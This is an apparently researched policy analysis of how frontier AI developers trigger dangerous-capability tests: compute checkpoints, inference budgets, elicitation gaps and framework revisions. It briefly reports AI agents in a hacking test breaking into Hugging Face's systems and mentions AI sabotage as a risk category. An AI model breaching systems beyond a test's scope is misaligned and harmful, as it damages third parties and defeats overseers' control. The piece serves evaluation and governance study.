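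METR's work on o1 also shows how much results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. With METR's standard scaffold, o1 appeared weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time. After METR adapted the scaffold, partly by letting o1 choose among six options at each step, o1 did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had with the standard scaffold, and about as well as people given two hours per task. Even then, METR thought that about 70 percent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 misused its tools. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats o1 was trained on. If METR had stopped at the first result, it would have reported that the new training method had achieved very little.

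Anthropic was the most open about its own lapses. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months. It had also replaced its autonomy tests with ones it considered better, without updating the policy.

The three days hardly matter, but the other two admissions are more serious. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or generating several answers and keeping the best. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. But Davidson and colleagues estimate that leaving out either method could by itself use up a sixfold buffer on some tests.

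In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It said no available technique could predict this confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered this acceptable as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic published that argument about a month after OpenAI announced o1.

The three-day delay is also the only case in this record where a company says that the calendar, rather than a product launch, determined when it had to test.

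### Astra, August 2026

The cases so far concern products that were about to go on sale, but OpenAI's most serious finding concerned a model it was still developing. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

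OpenAI reached the judgement the night before the announcement, based on expert opinions and internal tests from the preceding few days. It did not explain why it ran the tests then. A scheduled round, a jump in some other score, preparation for release or a staff decision could have triggered them.

OpenAI had been using Astra on difficult work before then. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced on the previous Sunday that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematics problems, for about $2,000 each. So at least five days passed between Astra's first known successes and the public judgement about hacking. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long Astra had been running before those successes, or whether earlier tests had found it safe.

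The final assessment took until September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by experts, it also broke through the defenses of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

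OpenAI's ratings for hacking rose quickly, from Low for o1 in December 2024 to Medium for deep research in February 2025. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High, and six months later the first Critical one was in development. OpenAI revised its definitions during this period, so the ratings are not exactly comparable.

The August judgement affected development as well as release. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included more isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organizations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

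Astra's part in the wider slowdown is less clear. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned run. It cited both the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In September, it described the two-week pause as following the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no part. The Astra judgement by itself clearly stopped some work on Astra, but the break-in probably contributed at least as much to the two-week pause.

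### Did releases make the checkpoint redundant?

Releases were so frequent in 2024 and 2025 that a company testing each one would hardly have needed another schedule. OpenAI assigned risk ratings to o1-preview, o1, o3-mini, deep research, o3 and ChatGPT agent within about ten months. The longest gap between two consecutive reports in this series was about three months, the testing interval in Anthropic's original policy. The tests at these releases also worked as intended, producing results such as the higher ratings for weapons and hacking and the evidence that led to stronger safeguards. If the only goal was to test new models before the public could use them, the compute checkpoint was redundant.

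Developers also test new releases that a compute rule would not cover. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, launched in June 2026, states that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but Anthropic still ran a full set of tests before release. In August, OpenAI published a new card for updated versions of two GPT-5.6 models, which kept their old names, and treated both as High for biology and hacking.

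But companies frequently released models because they were competing for customers, and a safety policy cannot rely on that. A developer that withholds its best model, for commercial reasons or out of caution, has no launch to prompt a test, so it would know less about that model than about the ones it released.

A model can also do harm before release if staff misuse it, thieves steal it, or it acts in ways nobody intended. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI later concluded that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the break-in, which implies that the agents in the test were running without them. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, so a test just before launch would be too late to establish that they were needed.

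OpenAI and Anthropic both ran tests during training, and OpenAI announced its concern about Astra more than three weeks before it was ready to say that release was near. The record does not show that either company left internal models untested, but outsiders have no way to check. An early version of o3 was powering deep research at least seven weeks before OpenAI published a card for o3, and there is no public record of any test of Astra before August. OpenAI may have tested both models every week, but it has not published a schedule and could stop testing without anyone noticing.

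So the second reading, that testing at release leaves internal models uncovered, is right about the companies' promises, even if their practice was better. The compute checkpoint would not necessarily have filled the gap. In principle it applies to a model whether or not anyone plans to sell it, and Anthropic's version applied even during training. But the largest run that OpenAI held back in August 2026 was a reinforcement learning run, which would not show up in pretraining loss. A calendar trigger would still have required a test of Astra eventually, but with a six-month interval that test could have come long after the model began solving open problems in mathematics.

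## Can a capability test be trusted when results depend on the inference budget?

Testing every model at release avoids a missed checkpoint, but testers still have to decide how long the model may work on each task. A model that fails a hacking task after 2 million tokens may succeed after 50 million. Inference scaling therefore weakens capability thresholds as well as compute checkpoints, because a model can have a dangerous ability and still score low. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at run time, finds that compute-based rules typically make no assumption about inference. Every capability test, however, assumes some limit on inference, often without stating it, because the testers have to stop the model at some point.

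### One point on a curve

METR (2026) describes an AI agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) by a curve that relates its score to the money, tokens or time it uses. A typical test measures the score at one budget. That works well if the curve has flattened by that point, because a larger budget would give about the same score. If the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the agent could achieve with a larger budget.

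Testing at a single budget can also hide progress. Suppose an older and a newer model both solve 15 percent of a set of tasks at the test's budget. With ten times as many tokens, the older model solves 20 percent and the newer one 60 percent. The test would rank them equal, although only the newer one might be dangerous.

METR also lists the reverse measure, the spending needed to reach a fixed score. This is closer to what a safety policy needs, since it shows how much someone would have to pay to get dangerous work out of the model. But it gives no figure for a model that never reached the score during testing.

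### What each further gain costs

Charts of these curves usually put the inference budget on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the budget by the same factor. A straight rising line therefore means that equal gains require larger and larger increases in the budget, although it looks like steady progress for steady increases. If each step is a doubling, every further gain requires adding as much as the whole budget so far.

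The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, found such a line in hacking tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings:

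gain per doubling = (30 − 5) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

Suppose that a million tokens cost $1, which is roughly what AISI's most expensive runs imply, and that each attempt uses its whole budget.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Extra cost of the last 5.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $2 | 5% | |
| 4 million | $4 | 10% | $2 |
| 8 million | $8 | 16% | $4 |
| 16 million | $16 | 21% | $8 |
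| 32 million | $32 | 27% | $16 |
| 64 million | $64 | 32% | $32 |

The last gain costs 16 times as much as the first. If the line stayed straight, a 50 percent success rate would take about 660 million tokens, or $660 per attempt. That is a poor return for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but it might seem cheap to someone who needs only one working attack.

### How much the budget changes the results

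For that study, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than usual on some of their private hacking tests. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one action and reading its result. Recent models benefited more than older ones from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

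In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues extended the work to other subjects. They tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five sets of tasks, with ten runs per task. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and when a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain |
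|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

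The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. TerminalBench's small gain is a little misleading, because the budget rose by less than half and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench is the clearest case where more tokens hardly helped.

In half the runs, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. With this feedback, the larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15 points instead of 8. Hackers get such feedback automatically, because they can see whether an attack got in, but a person following instructions for a biological weapon may have to wait weeks for a laboratory result. So hacking tests are probably more sensitive to the budget than biology tests. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's hacking data, in which all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. HealthBench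 is only weak evidence for the biology side, since medical advice is very different from weapons work.

The budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this time horizon from about two hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

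AISI says results depend on the inference budget because longer tasks need more tokens. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

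These effects are large compared with the safety buffers in the early policies. At Ord's conversion rate between inference and pretraining, a twentyfold difference in inference budget between testers and attackers has about the same effect as 4 to 20 times more pretraining, while Anthropic's buffer was a factor of six.

### Where a bigger budget made little difference

However, METR (2026) found a case where a larger budget made little difference. In a comparison of the software used to run agents, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens on METR's mostly software-based tasks. Performance with one setup showed no clear plateau, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

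METR's measurement was too imprecise to detect a modest effect. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The measurement should still have detected a sevenfold increase like the one AISI reported.

The two results can both be right. METR started with more than three times AISI's smallest budget, and McFadyen and colleagues also found little gain from very large budgets on SWE-Bench Pro. METR's tasks may also be too short to show the benefit of a very large budget. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR checks after each round whether the model had enough tokens, which seems a reasonable way to justify a single budget, but testers who never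 try a larger budget lack that justification.

Newer hacking tests still often have tight limits. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for attacks on websites and 500 for attacks that spread through a network, with a two-hour limit on each. *RangeFactory* (2026) allows 300 turns and one hour, and counts running out of budget as failure. The best model failed on nearly half of its simulated networks, but the failure rate alone doesn't show how many of those it could have broken into with more time.

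### Anthropic's $1,000 rule

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed roughly $1,000 of inference per attempt at each self-copying task, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Testers could stop early if the model was clearly making no progress. They were also supposed to raise the budget to account for known improvements in running or prompting the model that they had not yet implemented. For example, if a known method would halve the cost of running the model, the test should have allowed about $2,000.

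The rule implies a labor cost of $125 an hour, which is still close to the $150 that METR (2026) used for skilled programmers in a study of AI research. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so the $1,000 that Anthropic's rule allows for inference on one attempt would cover about 100 average runs or at least 16 of the most expensive ones. Unlike a limit on tokens or steps, a dollar limit also allows more inference as tokens get cheaper.

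In 2023, agents probably couldn't have made good use of $1,000. According to AISI, many earlier models soon stopped improving because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Agents in 2026 can keep working for much longer, so a rule that was once mostly a formality would now be demanding.

Anthropic's rule of one success in ten tries also partly compensated for small budgets. If AISI's example rates applied to a single task, a model with a 5 percent chance on each try would pass 40 percent of the time, and one with a 30 percent chance would pass 97 percent of the time. But repetition helps only if a short attempt can complete the task. A model that needs 30 million tokens to work through a network will fail all ten tries if each is limited to 2 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that several short attempts were a poorer substitute for one long attempt on tasks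 in a lasting environment, such as a computer system, than on plain questions.

The eight-hour figure is the weakest part of the rule today, because models now attempt much longer tasks. At the same hourly rate, the budget would be $2,500 for The Last Ones and about $21,000 for a month of work. The rule would have lasted better if it had set an hourly rate instead of a fixed sum.

Matching the budget to an expert's wages also tests only whether the model can do the task as cheaply as the expert. An attacker may be willing to pay more, either because no expert will help or because a successful attack would be worth far more than the wages. The comparison can leave out other costs, such as experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs when METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic partly allowed for this, for instance by giving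 the agent a cloud account with at least $250 in it for a task that involved fine-tuning a model.

Cost is hardly a reason to avoid such tests. Ten tries at each of five tasks would cost at most $50,000 in inference, about a sixth of what DeepSeek spent on the reasoning stage of R1.

### When a company sells more thinking

Some products give customers more inference on a model that the company has already tested. For example, OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025. *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'* (Johnivan, 2025) quotes release notes that describe it as a version of o3 "designed to think longer". *OpenAI o3‑pro* (First AI Movers) gives its price as $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) notes that OpenAI charged ten times more for the versions that used the most inference.

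OpenAI did not publish a separate safety report for o3-pro. *OpenAI launches o3-pro model for high-stakes tasks* reported that its safety details were in the existing card for the o3 family. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* had placed o3 below the High threshold in all three areas of risk. Relying on that card is defensible if the original tests already gave o3 as much thinking and as many attempts as o3-pro would use. If they didn't, the card describes a lower level of capability than the one OpenAI was selling.

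Google did assess its equivalent separately, and published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* on August 1, 2025. According to The Decoder, Google carried out a full safety review because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models. It found that Deep Think might have reached the early-warning level for helping people with few resources to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

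Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* defines an alert as a sign that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported alert was about hacking, and the separate review of Deep Think raised a new concern about weapons. A company that relied on the earlier card would have missed that concern.

Google also had a more powerful version of Deep Think, which spent hours on mathematical olympiad problems and reached gold-medal standard, but gave it only to selected mathematicians and researchers. The much faster public version reached bronze-medal standard, so its test results are weak evidence of what the slower version could do.

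It is becoming harder to distinguish a new product from a new setting. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI introduced an "Extra High" setting that makes the model think for longer. OpenAI used that setting for the performance tests in its announcement, and dangerous-capability tests need to allow at least as much thinking.

### Does the cost keep attackers away?

High running costs limit some dangers. If a developer reaches a new ability level by using 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord argues that this would reduce the immediate effects of a powerful model and make stolen weights less valuable, since the thief would still have to pay to run them. Governments and safety researchers might also get to study an ability before many people could afford it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord contrasted a human-level system that costs $1 an hour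 with one that costs $10,000. He also described how a preview of o3 wrote as much text as the Encyclopaedia Britannica to solve a puzzle that a person would do for less than $5.

This protects best against harms that require running a model at a huge scale. Ord also points out that someone seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon may need a model to do well on only a few tasks. If enough inference can make up for less training, more models become good enough for that person.

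Redwood Research prefers to compare the cost of inference with the cost of human labor, and in hacking, inference already costs much less. An expert would charge about $2,500 for The Last Ones, while thirty million tokens would cost about $30 at the price assumed above. Even if the newest models cost ten times as much per token and most attempts failed, the price alone would not deter a criminal group.

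### How to test with the budget in mind

The easiest remedy is for testers to state the limits they used, including tokens, turns, time and money. AISI notes that some organizations now do this, though not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues go further and recommend publishing the whole curve of results against inference budget and comparing models at equal budgets.

Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for one call to the model, then test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would have forced OpenAI to show that its tests of o3 covered o3-pro. But, as the paper also notes, an agent can make hundreds of calls during one task, so a limit per call doesn't limit the total. And if the model's weights are public, the developer cannot control the budget at all.

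Testers also need to know when to stop increasing the budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra compute still lets a model solve new tasks. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At a very small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Its minimum is a good estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay, but an attacker who cares more about succeeding than about saving money might spend much more.

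Some attackers could use more inference compute than any practical test. To estimate their success rate, testers could measure success at several smaller budgets and extrapolate to a realistic attacker's budget, but extrapolation magnifies small errors. In the worked example, success rates of 5 percent at 2 million tokens and 16 percent at 8 million predict about 30 percent at 50 million. If chance moved the second figure by three points either way, the prediction would range from about 24 to 38 percent. An agent given a large budget may also plan differently from the start, so the early part of a long run may not match a short one. AISI still lists forecasting from smaller runs as an open problem, and the forecasts may be least reliable for new models, which tend to gain most at large budgets.

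A reassuring test result becomes outdated as inference prices fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, an attacker with $1,000 will be able to buy in a year what costs $5,000 to $10,000 today. A developer could allow for this by testing with the larger budget before release. It could also retest old models as prices fall and add safeguards if the results get worse. For a model with public weights, only the first option offers much protection, because the developer cannot take the model back.

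## How did developers change their triggers, and why?

By the end of February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all dropped their compute steps. All of these changes came after o1, but the companies' explanations only partly support the idea that reasoning models caused them. OpenAI cited advances in reasoning when it revised its framework, but it never said they were why it removed the twofold rule. Anthropic does not mention reasoning models in its changelog, which covers every version of its policy up to July 2026.

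| Revision | What prompts tests or a published analysis | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x effective compute, six months of accumulated improvements, or an officer's decision | workload, and an immature science of evaluation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | a deployment that might reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | more frequent releases, thanks to reasoning advances |
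| Anthropic, February 2026 | a report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | competition between developers |
| OpenAI, September 2026 (guidelines only) | continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run | growing risks during training |

### Anthropic keeps the fourfold step

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, about a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. It kept the fourfold step but lengthened the calendar trigger from three months to six. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is plausible, because Anthropic wanted a full assessment to take about a month, so testers on a three-month schedule would have spent a third of the year on routine rounds.

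The timing was still unfortunate, because the calendar-based trigger was the only numerical one in Anthropic's policy that would reliably have caught gains like o1's. As a catch-all, Anthropic did add a provision letting its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, order a full assessment at any time.

Anthropic also removed the sixfold safety buffer, writing that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. Testers now had to informally forecast how much widely available elicitation techniques would improve and how the model would score on the same tasks at the next round of testing. If a model was just below a dangerous level, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

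The loss was limited because Anthropic had never tied its pass marks to that factor. But outsiders could dispute the fixed number, and Anthropic offered no standard for judging whether an informal forecast was good enough.

Anthropic also dropped the rule that testers had to allow for improvements that cost less than 1 percent as much as training. From October 2024, testers had to show that a model was unlikely to become dangerous "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". An enhancement counts as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential information or much custom infrastructure.

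The two rules treat reasoning training differently. DeepSeek's reasoning stage added about 5 percent to its model's chip hours, so the old rule would have left it out. Under the new rule, the price matters less than who knows the method. In October 2024 OpenAI's method was secret, so it would not have counted. After DeepSeek published its own version in January 2025, a group with about $300,000 to spend on chips might have been able to copy it, though it might also have needed a good deal of infrastructure. The word "surprising" leaves a bigger gap, because it exempts advances like o1, which surprised most people outside OpenAI.

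Probably the most useful change concerned the burden of proof rather than compute. Under its first policy, Anthropic had to raise its safeguards if a model passed tests it had fixed in advance. Under the second, it had to raise them unless it could make a convincing case that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The new burden of proof is a large part of why Claude Opus 4 was released under level 3 protections.

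Reasoning models probably had little to do with Anthropic's 2024 revision. The company's explanations concern its own first year under the policy, and the revision came only a month after o1, which left little time to redesign the policy in response. The remark that specific methods "may become outdated when new research developments are introduced" might refer to o1, but it would fit many other developments.

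Anthropic's later amendments are better evidence. After releasing its first reasoning model in February 2025, Anthropic amended the policy in March and again in May, and left the fourfold step unchanged both times. But in March it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic thought the promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in neat levels.

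### Risk Reports replace the checkpoint

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has neither the fourfold step nor the six-month trigger. Anthropic instead promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must describe its tests of the covered models and the safeguards in place, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy because of competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore turned its strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry and made narrower promises about what it would do alone.

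This explains why Anthropic no longer promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did, but not why a fourfold rise in effective compute should no longer prompt a test. The policy contains no separate argument for that change. Anthropic was already testing its new models at release, so perhaps nobody thought the compute trigger was worth keeping. Reasoning models may have contributed by making pretraining a poorer guide to what a new model could do, but 17 months had passed since o1, and Anthropic didn't cite this as a reason.

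The new timetable sets when Anthropic publishes reports. It affects testing only indirectly, because Anthropic needs test results to write a report but decides when to collect them.

Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than those models in automated AI research or "high-stakes misalignment", meaning sabotage by an AI system that people rely on heavily.

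Anthropic compares each new model with those it has already analyzed, so a run of modest improvements will eventually add up to a significant one. OpenAI's old breakthrough clause had no such mechanism. Anthropic's 2024 policy defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements, but Anthropic has attached no number to the similar phrase "significantly more capable".

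The 30-day limit runs from when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about an internal model. The policy sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion, so the 30 days never start for a model that nobody assesses. However, Anthropic commits to covering any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This commitment is easier to apply because staff know what they are using a model for even when they don't know how capable it is.

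Anthropic has also narrowed the rule for internal models. In February the rule covered any internal model that posed significant extra risks under any of Anthropic's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By July it covered only misalignment and automated research. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the May revision as one that "refines our approach to off-cycle updates", which gives little idea of what changed. The narrower rule is defensible because terrorists can't ordinarily use a model that Anthropic hasn't released, but they could use a stolen one, and theft was among the main concerns of the 2023 policy.

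### Scaling arithmetic as a speedometer

Anthropic still uses the arithmetic of effective compute only in its threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

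To explain what doubling means, Anthropic gives an example in which developers use three times more compute each year and their methods become three times more efficient:

one year at the normal rate: 3 × 3 = 9x effective compute

one year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81x effective compute

The second figure is 81 rather than 18 because a year at double speed contains two ordinary years of growth, each of which multiplies effective compute by nine. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the speed of progress.

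At 9x a year, effective compute rises fourfold about every seven and a half months, so the old checkpoint's six-month calendar trigger would normally have come first. At 81x a year, a fourfold rise takes less than four months, which would have put the compute trigger first. Anthropic offered 9x only as an illustration. But if its real pace was anything like that, the calendar trigger had been setting the maximum interval since 2024, and the company gave up little by dropping the compute trigger and more by dropping the calendar trigger at the same time.

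Anthropic has found this threshold hard to pin down. In February 2026 it asked whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July it was comparing the current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. That fastest period probably includes the surge from reasoning training, which would make the threshold harder to reach. A jump in progress from a new method that human researchers invented would not cross the threshold, however large it was, because automation would not have caused it.

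The July version also covers the case where progress would have slowed by half without AI tools but stays steady with them. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed in that case, because the slowdown and the help from AI might continue to cancel out. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic estimated from its own measurements that the acceleration in early 2026 was a factor of 1.9 to 4.3. Nearly all of that range is above two, so the verdict would depend mostly on whether automated research had caused the acceleration, which no index can show.

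Crossing the threshold makes outside review compulsory if Anthropic also removes important information from the public version of a Risk Report. Crossing it does not change when Anthropic runs tests.

### OpenAI switches from doublings to deployments

OpenAI replaced its framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it published its safety results for o3. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models. An appendix to the new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists 12 key changes but omits the removal of the twofold rule and of the clause about major algorithmic breakthroughs.

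OpenAI now decides whether to test by looking at what it is about to deploy. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risks. (A Safeguards Report sets out the protections for a deployment and the evidence that they work.) OpenAI's examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release, with o1 and o3 given as instances
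- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- major changes to the way people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights
- minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) whose capabilities rise unexpectedly far

Each covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous abilities.

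OpenAI's argument for automated tests is the clearest link between reasoning models and any of these revisions. OpenAI wrote that it could release better models more often because reasoning advances unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". A company that releases models so often needs tests that are practical to run on every release. This suggests that counting doublings of compute had stopped being useful, though OpenAI did not say so.

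The new rule suits reasoning models better because it would have covered o1 no matter how little compute it took to train. OpenAI also told its testers to use the most capable settings available, which deals with part of the inference-budget problem. It told them to treat any single result as a lower bound.

The weakness is that someone has to guess a model's abilities before deciding whether to test them. This matters little for major releases, which OpenAI will test anyway, but more for updates, which the framework covers only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. Testing is the usual way to find that out. When OpenAI released o3-pro two months later without a separate safety report, whether it had to run new tests depended largely on its own view of how much the longer thinking had improved o3.

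OpenAI also dropped its fixed schedule for testing during training. The old rule called for tests at each doubling, whether or not a launch was near. Under the new rule, OpenAI will test at a point it considers suitable during development if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release. An accurate forecast might lead to earlier tests than the doubling rule would have, but if the forecast underestimates the risk, OpenAI may not test the model until the launch approaches.

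In a smaller change, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work under the framework. This removed information that outsiders had found useful. The hacking rating had risen from Low for o1 to Medium for deep research, a public sign of how quickly reasoning models were improving. Under the new system, both models would simply have counted as below High.

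### Objections to OpenAI's new scope

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company had backed away from testing fine-tuned versions of its models without listing this among its changes. The two documents support his objection. In 2023, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for specific misuses. In 2025, it said only that testers might do such fine-tuning if the company planned to publish a model's weights.

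A footnote in OpenAI's framework says that if the original model was below High, a fine-tuned or distilled version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to think its capabilities have risen significantly. This is sensible for most fine-tuning, which changes little besides a model's style or subject knowledge. But reasoning training also further trains an existing model, and it can bring large gains for little compute. OpenAI's own reasoning models are still covered, because the framework deals with frontier releases separately. OpenAI also treats opening a model to customers' fine-tuning as a change that can require a new assessment. A derived model could still go without extra safety measures if nobody expects it to be much better.

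In the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". One of his complaints was that it hardly describes the tests, so readers have to look for them in system cards. The schedule is also vague. For example, OpenAI promises "periodic deeper dives" to check its automated tests but doesn't say how often. OpenAI argues that it needs methods that can keep up with faster releases, and it leaves doubtful cases to the Safety Advisory Group. It could have done both and still set a fixed minimum interval.

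Persuasion also left the list of tracked risks, so results there can no longer trigger stronger safeguards under the framework. OpenAI argued that many of these risks need a society-wide response and that they don't meet its definition of severe harm. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and by monitoring for misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society may also need to respond to persuasion, but didn't think that excused OpenAI from addressing it. He also reported a response from o3 that called the argument unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI dropped the category even though two of its reasoning models, o1 and deep research, had received a Medium risk rating for persuasion.

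The press paid more attention to a clause about competitors. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable protections. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported the change as meaning that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause changes how OpenAI may respond to a test result but not when it tests.

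### Triggers during reinforcement learning

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by September 1, 2026, when it rated Astra Critical for hacking and cited the same framework, announced more than 16 months earlier.

OpenAI had already said on August 18, after the Hugging Face break-in and the first evidence about Astra, that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organizations. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

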